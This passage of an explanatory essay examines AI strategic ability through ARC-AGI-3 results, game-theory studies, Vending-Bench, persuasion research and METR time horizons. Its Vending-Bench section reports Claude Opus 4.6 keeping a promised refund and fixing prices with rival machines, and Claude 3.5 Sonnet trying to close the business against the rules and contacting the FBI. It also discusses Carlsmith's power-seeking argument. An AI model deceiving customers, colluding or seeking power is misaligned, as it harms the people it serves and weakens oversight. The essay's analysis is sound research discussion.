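| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later Standard scores come from Faisal. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table that doesn't list the harness used. The table's entries for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match those models' Provider Adapter scores, so the Fable figure is probably a Provider Adapter score too.

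Most of the rise happened between July and September. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, so the new models released over the previous two months had brought no improvement.

Much smaller systems also did well. In the 2026 contest, entries had to run on limited hardware without an internet connection, and the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The agent tested hypotheses a few actions at a time. It kept files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas so it could still use them after the start of the game had dropped out of its input.

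### The harness dispute

The Provider Adapter came out of an argument in July about why OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on these games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blamed much of the low score on the official harness. After every action, it discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once the total passed 175,000 characters. That is room for about 40 grids of 4,096 cells each, but some levels take 50 actions.

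When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarized the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize defended its approach by arguing that a comparison is fair only if every company's model runs in the same setup. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet then said he accepted general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3, but not harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

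ARC Prize had good evidence for rejecting these. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness using three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. A harness like this can contain its designers' understanding of particular games, which doesn't help with a game that works differently.

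Other custom harnesses are harder to dismiss. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way. The score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran games where the model scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. But they did not change the model's weights or tell it the rules of any game. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently do most of the individual steps already and needed a method for organizing them, which engineers could supply. This fits a difference of degree between humans and AI systems better than a difference of kind.

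GPT-6 Astra's two scores revived the dispute. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses.

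The criticism of that comparison is fair, but the headline is overstated. With the Standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, and when GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning, it reached only 38.3%. That test used the public games, which *ARC-AGI-3* describes as easier than the private ones but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes as harder. A difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points, so the model must have improved a great deal as well.

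The Standard harness makes a model work like a person who forgets every thought after pressing a key and has to rely on notes. It is useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions and for testing how well a model judges what is worth writing down. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do when it runs roughly as its developer intended. Its conditions are also closer to those of the human players, who had no notepad but remembered their earlier thoughts.

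The Provider Adapter score is therefore the better one for comparison with people. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, but few people would do well under those conditions.

One of ARC Prize's results suggests that the notes matter a lot. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort but 35.2% with none. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

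### How GPT-6 Astra played

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that the leading models either failed to understand a game or, once they understood it, played it about as efficiently as people. It had expected even a model that could finish the games to need much more exploration than a person, as programs that try one action after another do.

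ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions, not reasoning, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The human testers cost about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses. Astra needed less experience than people to learn a game, the kind of efficiency Chollet's definition emphasizes, but it cost far more.

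ARC Prize also studied the notes Astra wrote for itself with the Standard harness. The model invented a shorthand for each game. In a game with mechanisms that grow and shrink, one note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the mechanisms of color 8 and color 10 in a particular order. Another note listed which cell to click for each operation. In a different game, Astra noted the turn and its coordinates, and that it was facing west and carrying nothing.

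These notes are good evidence that Astra was building a small world model, like Beth's map in the earlier example, rather than memorizing moves, like Alice's routes. A list of successful key presses would be useless on the next level, where the layout is different, but a rule about what a key does would still apply.

In a separate test, ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. AlphaZero also planned by searching through possible moves, but people had to give it a program with the exact rules of the game, whereas Astra worked out the rules by playing and wrote the program itself. The human testers had no such tools, so this result reflects both the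 model and its software.

The scores don't measure lasting learning. The model's weights don't change during a game, so everything it learns is in its input or its notes. The harness clears both when the game ends, so the model is no better at the next one, whereas a person might be.

The other doubt is whether the models had already practiced. *ARC-AGI-3* warned that a developer could train a model on many synthetic games of the same type, and outsiders can't rule this out for any of the leading models. Such training would help less here than with the grid puzzles, because the designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones and required each game to be new. But a model that had practiced on thousands of games without instructions would still be better prepared than a person who hadn't trained for the test.

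### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

The foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it maintained this position in September. It called Astra's result a major milestone and agreed that the model could figure out how an unfamiliar environment works and achieve goals in it without specific instructions. But the games have a narrow format, with deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals.

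In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player who clicks once and sees the bar turn can therefore rely on that click to turn it again in the same situation. A shopkeeper who cuts a price and sells more that week has learned much less, because the weather or a competitor's closure might have caused the increase.

A closed-ended game has a fixed condition for winning, and players find out immediately when they have met it, so they can easily correct a wrong guess about the goal. Someone who pursues the wrong aim in a career or a company may not find out for years, and there may be no single right aim.

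ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to release in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

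## What strategic thinking consists of

Strategic thinking combines several abilities, and a system can have some of them without the rest. The ARC-AGI-3 games test a few of them, but no rival reacts to the player's moves, and the designer has already chosen the goal. Business decisions usually require choosing a goal and dealing with rivals who react.

Suppose Nina owns a small company that sells appointment software to dentists. She is deciding whether to sell to veterinarians too, in a market that one larger company dominates.

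### The parts of a strategy

Nina needs a world model that covers how many clinics there are, what they pay now and what it would cost to adapt her software. It also has to include other agents, who react to her, unlike streets on a map. The larger company may ignore her if it expects her to fail, or halve its price if it expects her to succeed. To predict its response, she has to work out what its managers believe about her.

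She also has to choose her goals. She might want the highest income, a company she can sell in five years, or free evenings, and the best decision would be different for each. Some goals are only steps toward others. If she aims to sign 50 clinics by December because she wants a higher income, she should drop the target once it no longer helps her earn more.

Looking ahead means comparing where different choices lead, including the later choices they open or close.

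Some resources are useful whatever she decides. Cash, skilled staff and a good reputation would help her enter the new market, defend the old one or do something she hasn't thought of yet. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly this: whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. He argues that capable planners would by default have a reason to gain and keep it. This argument concerns what would be useful to a planner, so it doesn't show that any existing system behaves this way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong conceptual arguments that some AI systems would seek power but limited empirical evidence, at a time when AI agents were much weaker than they are now.

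Finally, she has to revise the plan, which requires telling bad luck from a bad idea. Suppose she thinks the product is equally likely to be good or poor, and that one clinic in five will buy a good product but only one in 20 will buy a poor one. After one refusal, the chance that it is poor rises only to 54%. After ten straight refusals, it is 85%. Quitting after the first refusal would therefore be too hasty, but by the tenth she should change the plan.

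These abilities don't have to belong to one person. A board can set a company's goals while consultants draw up the plan. Likewise, a user can choose an AI agent's goal while the harness keeps the records the agent needs to revise its plan.

### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith divides the subject differently because he wants to identify AI systems that could take power from humans. He looks for three properties.

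- **Advanced capabilities:** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. Several smaller systems working together can qualify.
- **Agentic planning:** The system uses models of the world to make plans that further its objectives, and carries them out.
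- **Strategic awareness:** As described earlier, the system plans with a reasonably accurate model of what gaining or keeping power would bring about.

He attaches caveats to each. The standard for advanced capabilities is imprecise, because the skills that bring power change with technology and society. Agentic planning doesn't require permanent or long-term goals, or a numerical objective stored in the system. A system that plans only when given a task can qualify. Its behavior only has to be close enough to planning for people to predict it on that basis. Someone who books a flight, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack is planning, unlike someone who pulls a hand off a hot stove.

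Strategic awareness comes in degrees. Carlsmith doubted that self-driving cars qualified, since they combine a route map with short-term predictions about traffic.

A model that only writes a business plan for Nina, like the oracle in the earlier example, isn't necessarily an agentic planner. An agent that spends months winning customers for her is much more likely to be one. But even an agent with all three properties could take its objective from Nina, so the properties don't include choosing goals, which many people have in mind when they say machines can't think strategically.

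Carlsmith doesn't assume that useful AI must be able to plan or have strategic awareness. Translation and protein classification, for example, don't seem to require strategic awareness, and specialized systems may need less of it. But he expects developers to have strong reasons to build systems with both abilities, because many valuable tasks benefit from them.

### The argument for watching strategic skill

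A forum post, *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, argues that people worried about losing control of AI should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents instead of AGI. Such agents are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The post lists three skills this usually takes: predicting the world, and especially people, in some broad domain; social skills such as persuasion, delegation and building coalitions; and planning and acquiring resources over years while adjusting to events. Among humans, leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have these skills.

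The post's main argument is that a strategist can get others to do what it cannot. An AI system that cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade a person to do it. So an agent could become dangerous while still worse than humans at many things, and a test of full generality would detect the danger too late.

This works well for Rubik's Cubes because anyone can check the result, but less well when the buyer can't judge the product. If Nina knew nothing about programming, she might hire a poor engineer and find out a year later. A strategist therefore needs to know enough about many fields to choose helpers and check their work, and the post's own list begins with prediction across a broad domain. The argument shows that a strategist can do without many abilities, but not that a narrow system could be a good strategist.

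In response to the objection that AGI would have strategic skill anyway, the post argues that a system better than humans at everything would also have many irrelevant abilities, some of which might be harder to build. It adds that an AI that rapidly improved other AI might still be a weak strategist, because it would have to learn about people mostly from records instead of by dealing with them. However, the post says this obstacle probably wouldn't last.

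It also admits that its milestone is as vague as the others. This vagueness is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the milestone as a warning, because strategic skill is hard to measure. Suppose a superior strategist wins 60% of contests against otherwise equal rivals. She will win at least three out of five about 68% of the time, but someone with no advantage will do so 50% of the time. A chief executive may make only a handful of major strategic decisions in a career, and nobody can rerun them. The standard is also changing, because the best groups of humans now use AI themselves.

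Still, the post is right to treat strategic skill as something to measure separately from breadth.

### The best next step and the best plan

Researchers describe a planning problem with four elements. A state is the situation at one moment, including everything that affects what can happen next. An action is a choice available in that state. A transition rule gives the state that follows each action, and a reward is the gain or loss from that step. A good plan has a high total reward.

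A short-sighted planner, often called greedy, chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, r. A planner that looks ahead chooses the action with the highest value of:

r + V

V is the largest total reward obtainable from the state that the action leads to.

A large chain of animal hospitals offers Nina an exclusive contract for custom software. She could instead build her own product. It would lose money at first, but she could later license it to her rival or sell it directly to clinics. The table shows her profits in thousands of dollars, using invented figures.

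| Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive contract: +50 | Maintain software: +10 | Maintain software: +10 | 70 |
| Own product: −20 | License to rival: +40 | Collect royalties: +5 | 25 |
| Own product: −20 | Sell to clinics: +20 | Sell to clinics: +90 | 90 |

The greedy choice is the contract, because +50 is more than −20. Nina can find the best plan by working backward. If she has her own product in year 2, licensing it is worth 40 + 5 = 45 from then on, and selling it directly is worth 20 + 90 = 110. So V is 110 after she builds the product, compared with 10 + 10 = 20 after she signs the contract. In year 1, the product is therefore worth −20 + 110 = 90 and the contract 50 + 20 = 70.

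Looking only two years ahead doesn't help her. The contract brings in 60 over that time and the product at most 20, so she would still sign. If she builds the product but becomes greedy in year 2, she will license it and end up with 25, the worst result.

The calculation is only as accurate as her prediction of what the rival will do. If the larger company cuts its price in year 3, direct sales might bring in 60 instead of 90, for a total of 60. She should prefer the contract if she thinks the chance of a price cut is more than two in three.

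### Whether step-by-step reasoning is short-sighted

Wang, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) that language models that reason step by step act like the greedy planner. They say a model picks whichever step looks most plausible next, and an early choice can rule out the best outcome before the model detects the problem.

The researchers tested this with questions that a model answers by following links in a network of facts, for example from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. Every network contained a path to the answer. The researchers kept the model and harness the same while changing how the model chose its moves. They also set traps, moves that looked best at first but led away from the answer.

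| Method | Took the trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short look-ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Beam search keeps several partial paths instead of one. It didn't prevent the early mistakes, because it still ranked paths by how good each step looked at the time. FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates paths about three moves long, has a language model score them, and uses the scores to revise its estimates of the earlier moves. It then makes one move and plans again. AlphaZero's search works similarly.

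When Wang and colleagues forced a correct first move, all the methods they compared did equally well, which is good evidence that early choices caused most of the failures. Planning also made up for model size in five of six comparisons, where the smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, did better with FLARE than the much larger GPT-4o did when choosing one step at a time.

The paper's broader claim, that reasoning is fundamentally different from planning, is weaker. The paper proves that for any way of scoring single steps, some environment exists in which the greedy planner gets no reward and a better planner gets an arbitrarily large one. But the proof works by choosing an environment to defeat that particular way of scoring. The same method would defeat any planner that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, as the two-year version of Nina's calculation shows.

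The proof also doesn't show that language models score only the next step. A model that writes "if I sign this exclusive contract, I can't sell to other clinics later" is looking ahead in words. A move's score can also include its long-term consequences, as AlphaZero's value estimates do, and choosing the highest-scoring move is then not short-sighted.

One of the paper's own results supports this objection. On simulated household tasks, a standard prompting method succeeded 61.3% of the time and FLARE 77.8%. A model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning reached 77.4%, and Wang and colleagues credit it with partial look-ahead. Their main tests used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which had far less of this training than the leading models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra, as its maze game showed, can write its own search program when it has the tools. Older models were short-sighted, but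 this looks more like a difference of degree than of kind.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Nina's rival is also looking ahead, and its best choice depends on hers. Economists study this problem with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

A player who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way guesses 22, and one more step gives 15. Researchers call these steps levels of reasoning, and the guess at level k is 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. The guesses approach zero as k increases. Zero is the game's only equilibrium, meaning that if everyone picks it, nobody can gain by changing their guess.

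In beauty contest games, people stop early when reasoning about what others will guess. The average first guess was 36.73 in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, and *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) found almost the same figure, 36.56. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) recounts that guesses in Nagel's experiment moved toward zero over repeated rounds.

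But zero is a bad guess against real people. If the average is 36.6, the target is 24.4. A guess of 22 is off by 2.4, the typical guess of 37 is off by 12.6, and zero is off by 24.4. The most rigorous player, who guesses zero, would do worse than an average one, because winning depends on estimating how far other people reason and going just one step further.

Language models often make this adjustment when told who their opponents are. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) asked 28 models to play against humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves. The 21 models that clearly distinguished between humans and AI had a median guess of 20 against humans, close to the best reply, and 0 against other AIs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, typically guessed 50 whatever the opponent.

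Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness, but a model could get the same result by learning from its training text that people usually guess well above zero and that computers are good at logic. The opponents also existed only as descriptions in the prompt. People make a similar adjustment. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), players competing for real money chose lower numbers against language models than against other people.

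*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) pitted models against records of real human players and gave the models the averages from earlier rounds. The best models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, won 17% of sessions, while Claude Opus 5 won 16% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 10%. The benchmark doesn't report how often a typical human won, so these figures can't show whether the models are better than people. A 17% win rate would be well above an equal share in a group of ten but below it in a group of four. The results do show that a newer model with more reasoning can do worse than an older one.

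A separate test suggests a possible reason. Huang and colleagues compared models' opening guesses with people's, and GPT-5.6 Sol's differed by nearly 35 points on average. The gap would be about that large if the model guessed close to zero while people averaged in the mid-thirties. The model may have solved the game correctly without taking into account who was playing.

### Revising a strategy over repeated games

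Repeated games test whether players change their plans as they learn about one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and can put some in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 but the group receives 1.6. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and give less over time. In Teo's experiment, Qwen 2.5 models kept their contributions flat or raised them, and didn't contribute less in the last round, when giving could no longer encourage others to give in return.

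Teo concludes that language models retrieve a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and then keep it. This conclusion is too broad for the evidence, since the largest model tested had only 32 billion parameters.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that larger models can behave quite differently. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. A player who builds trust while it is useful and knows when it stops being useful would do the same.

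Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. It may not have thought about the end of the game, or it may have given weight to fairness as well as points. Affonso could not rule out either explanation. A score measures strategic skill only if all players want the same thing, so a player with a different goal can look like a poor strategist.

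### Bounded rationality

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people can't make the calculations that classical economic theory assumes they make. He called this bounded rationality. People have limited time, knowledge and attention, so they rely on rules of thumb and often settle for an option that is good enough.

The limits matter even in small problems. If Nina has ten options each month, there are 10¹² possible plans for one year. At one second per plan, she would need about 32,000 years to compare them. A computer that checks a million plans per second would finish in 12 days, but checking every two-year plan would take it about 32 billion years. Machines therefore need shortcuts too, though theirs may differ from people's.

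People are strategists only in the limited sense that they look a few steps ahead, assume that others look less far, and correct themselves when they see the results. The old contrast between humans and machines exaggerates human ability if it implies that people work out the consequences of their whole situation.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) applies Simon's idea to the comparison between humans and AI. Teo proposes that human behavior in a familiar game is the textbook solution plus a correction for limited computation. In his view, language models give the textbook solution without the correction because they have read the solution and don't have to calculate it.

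This fits models that guess zero whoever the opponent is, but it doesn't fit much of the other evidence. In one study that Teo cites, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, although the textbook solution is never to cooperate. He also allows the textbook solution to vary from game to game, which makes the proposal hard to refute. Some of the human correction may have little to do with computation. When someone else divides a sum of money, people can do the arithmetic, but they often reject offers of less than about 30% and get nothing, because they dislike being treated unfairly.

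Changing the game makes it easier to test Teo's distinction between remembering and calculating. Suppose the winner is whoever comes closest to 10 more than three-fifths of the average. The equilibrium is then 25, because 0.6 × 25 + 10 = 25. A model that remembers the famous answer will choose zero, and one that works through the rules will choose 25.

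## How AI systems perform in games, simulated businesses and long projects

Strategy is easiest to test in a closed setting, such as a board game. A business or a long software project is more open, and one that starts well can still end badly months later.

### Poker and Diplomacy

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) describes Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm that beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Poker players can't see one another's cards, but they soon learn to fold against anyone who bets only on good hands. A strong player therefore also bluffs, at a carefully chosen rate. Suppose the pot holds $100 and Pluribus bets $100. An opponent who calls risks $100 to win $200. If a third of these bets are bluffs, the caller wins $200 one time in three and loses $100 the other two times, for an average of zero. The opponent then can't profit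 by calling more or less often.

The poker program Pluribus learned when to bet and bluff by playing against copies of itself for eight days, and during a game it refined its choices by searching a few moves ahead. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won about $5 per hand at stakes where the larger compulsory bet was $100. It did not study its opponents or adapt to their habits. This worked in poker, but it would fail in the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, where the winner has to estimate how many steps of reasoning other people will take.

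Meta built Cicero (2022) to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a European power. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nobody has to keep a promise. Cicero's planner predicted what the other players would do, given the board and their messages, and chose moves for Cicero and its partners. A language model then wrote messages to fit those moves. In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

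Cicero modeled its rivals, won allies and revised its plans, which is much of what Nina has to do to run her software company. But its designers gave it the goal and the exact rules, and trained its language model on about 40,000 Diplomacy games. Its planner could work out the value of an alliance with Turkey by simulating the board, though it couldn't represent a dentist or a price cut, just as AlphaZero's chess network couldn't represent a Go stone.

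### Counting squares in a corridor

General-purpose models can attempt any game anyone can describe to them, but some have failed at very simple ones. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse but can't pull them, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removed nearly all of this difficulty. Each of its 80 puzzles was a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between, so the player only had to keep moving in the same direction. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, and the models had to write out the whole solution without feedback from the game.

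DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b all did better on short corridors, got worse quickly when the solution took more than about 25 moves, and failed almost completely on the longest corridors. The paper's abstract suggests "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

The paper's analysis supports the more modest explanation that the models lost count. A corridor offers no real choices, so it barely tests planning. If a model has a 2% chance of miscounting at each square, it will get a 25-square corridor right 60% of the time and a 100-square corridor right only 13% of the time. Monti and colleagues also let GPT-5-mini use a conventional planning program, which cannot make an illegal move. This helped only a little, because the model often described a corridor of the wrong length and the program then solved the wrong puzzle.

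All three models date from 2025, so the study doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026. It also capped each answer at about 33,000 tokens, and some attempts reached the cap because the model kept repeating the same step. Newer models have done well on related tasks under easier conditions. For instance, GPT-6 Astra finished ARC-AGI-3 levels that require long sequences of moves, but it saw the grid after every action. The 25-move figure therefore describes some 2025 models answering without feedback and is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

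### Long video games

Pokémon Blue, a role-playing game from the 1990s, usually takes a person a few dozen hours to finish. The player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and defeats eight gym leaders before the final battles. Few mistakes are fatal, but the player has to remember where things are and what is left to do.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game in 2025. According to Google's technical report on the model, its first run took 813 hours, and a second run with a completed harness took about 406. An independent programmer built the harness, which gave the model a lot of help. It read map information from the game's memory and presented it as text. It also let the model call separately prompted copies of itself to find routes and solve boulder-pushing puzzles.

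Some of the failures came from false information in the model's own notes on the game, which could lead it to pursue an impossible goal for a long time. In one case, it looked for a drink that a guard wants in a later remake but that isn't in the original game. Once the history grew past about 100,000 tokens, the model also tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans.

A game this famous is a weak test of learning, because many guides to it are in the training data. This knowledge can also mislead a model, as it did with the drink from the remake. Still, the run is evidence that a 2025 model with a good harness could keep working toward a distant goal for hundreds of hours and eventually recover from its errors.

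### Running a vending machine

A real business, unlike a game, isn't designed to be winnable. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation from the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, tries to capture some of this by having an agent run a vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, fills the machine and sets prices. Simulated customers buy less when prices rise, and sales also vary with the weather and the day of the week. Each decision is easy, but the agent has to make thousands of them without losing track.

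Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for a human who spent five hours on the task. One person is a very weak baseline. The model was also erratic, and its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In one run, it assumed that a delivery had arrived because the expected date had come, and then could not stock the machine. It decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

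Such breakdowns had no clear relation to when the history outgrew the model's input limit, which suggests that a larger limit alone would not have prevented them. They more likely happened because the model misread an ordinary event, treated its mistake as a fact and based later decisions on it.

Andon Labs made the task harder in Vending-Bench 2, which it released in November 2025. The test runs for a simulated year, during which some suppliers overcharge or go out of business and deliveries can be late. GPT-5.1 finished with an average of $1,473. It relied too readily on suppliers, and once paid one that had closed. Gemini 3 Pro reached $5,478, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026.

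Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly eight times what Opus 4.6 made. That estimate comes from a calculation about suppliers and prices, and nobody knows whether an experienced shopkeeper would come close to it. The scores also predate the large improvement on ARC-AGI-3 between July and September 2026, so they probably understate what the latest models can do.

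A model can behave badly and still earn a high balance. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. In a version with competing machines, it arranged with its rivals to fix prices. These choices raised its score, and the prompt had told it to maximize its balance, but someone who wanted an honest shopkeeper would count them as failures.

Real customers add another difficulty. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. Training could explain some of this, since developers train chatbots to be helpful and a shopkeeper often has to refuse people.

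### Persuading people

Carlsmith lists persuasion among the tasks that bring power. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The donation result is the more convincing of the two, because people can say in a survey that they have changed their minds without acting on it. It is also hard to argue that the human side was weak, because it included professionals.

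Persuasion is only one part of strategy, and in the experiment the researchers decided what the AI should argue for and gave it someone to talk to. Nina would first have to decide whether to approach the clinics, an investor or her rival, and what to ask for. Cicero made such choices, but only among six other players on a known board. The study is strong evidence of one strategic skill at an expert level, but it tells us little about whether a model would use that skill well over a year.

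### How METR times a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how well models handle longer projects by their "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. In one that takes a person three seconds, the model has to say which of four files is a shell script, a small program of typed commands. In a 56-minute task, it has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster.

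METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks, and gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people take one, one and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8, or two hours. The ordinary average would be 3.3 hours, so the geometric mean gives less weight to one slow person.

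The agents then attempt each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

- t is the human time for the task.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, so the predicted chance is 50% when t equals h.

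A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem and the next step depends on what the programmer has already tried.

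Kwa and colleagues also examined why samples of runs had failed. A GPT-4 model from November 2023 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of 31 failed runs, while o1, a later reasoning model, did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, twice as many as GPT-4. Its failures came from harder tasks, so this doesn't show that o1 was less persistent. The results do suggest that better models learn to stop repeating failed actions before they learn when to give up on a whole plan.

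### The figures for November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the time horizon had been about one hour, and the long-run trend was for it to double every seven months.

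A rise from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, slightly slower than the reported rate. The two rates needn't match exactly, because METR fits its trend to many models and has changed its tasks since 2025. Both are much faster than the original rate of one doubling every seven months.

METR's update also covered tasks that need judgment, and models did worse on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

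### From half the time to four times in five

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so the 80% horizon is often more useful. The simplest way to estimate it is to assume a constant failure rate, which means that every hour of work carries the same risk of a fatal error. If the model completes half of all 27-hour tasks, its chance of completing a task of t hours is:

chance of success = (1/2)^(t ÷ 27)

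The predicted success rate is 80% when t is 27 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8), or 27 × 0.322 = 8.7 hours, so the 80% horizon should be a little under a third of the 50% horizon.

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate predicts. Kwa and colleagues found that they were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.8 hours. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) relayed METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate predicts 44 minutes at 80%. The gap was far wider for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR first estimated at 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, against a prediction of 4.7 hours.

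The table compares a constant failure rate with a METR-style curve for a 27-hour model. The curve's slope is chosen to make the 80% horizon one-fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | METR-style curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 94% |
| 5.4 hours | 87% | 80% |
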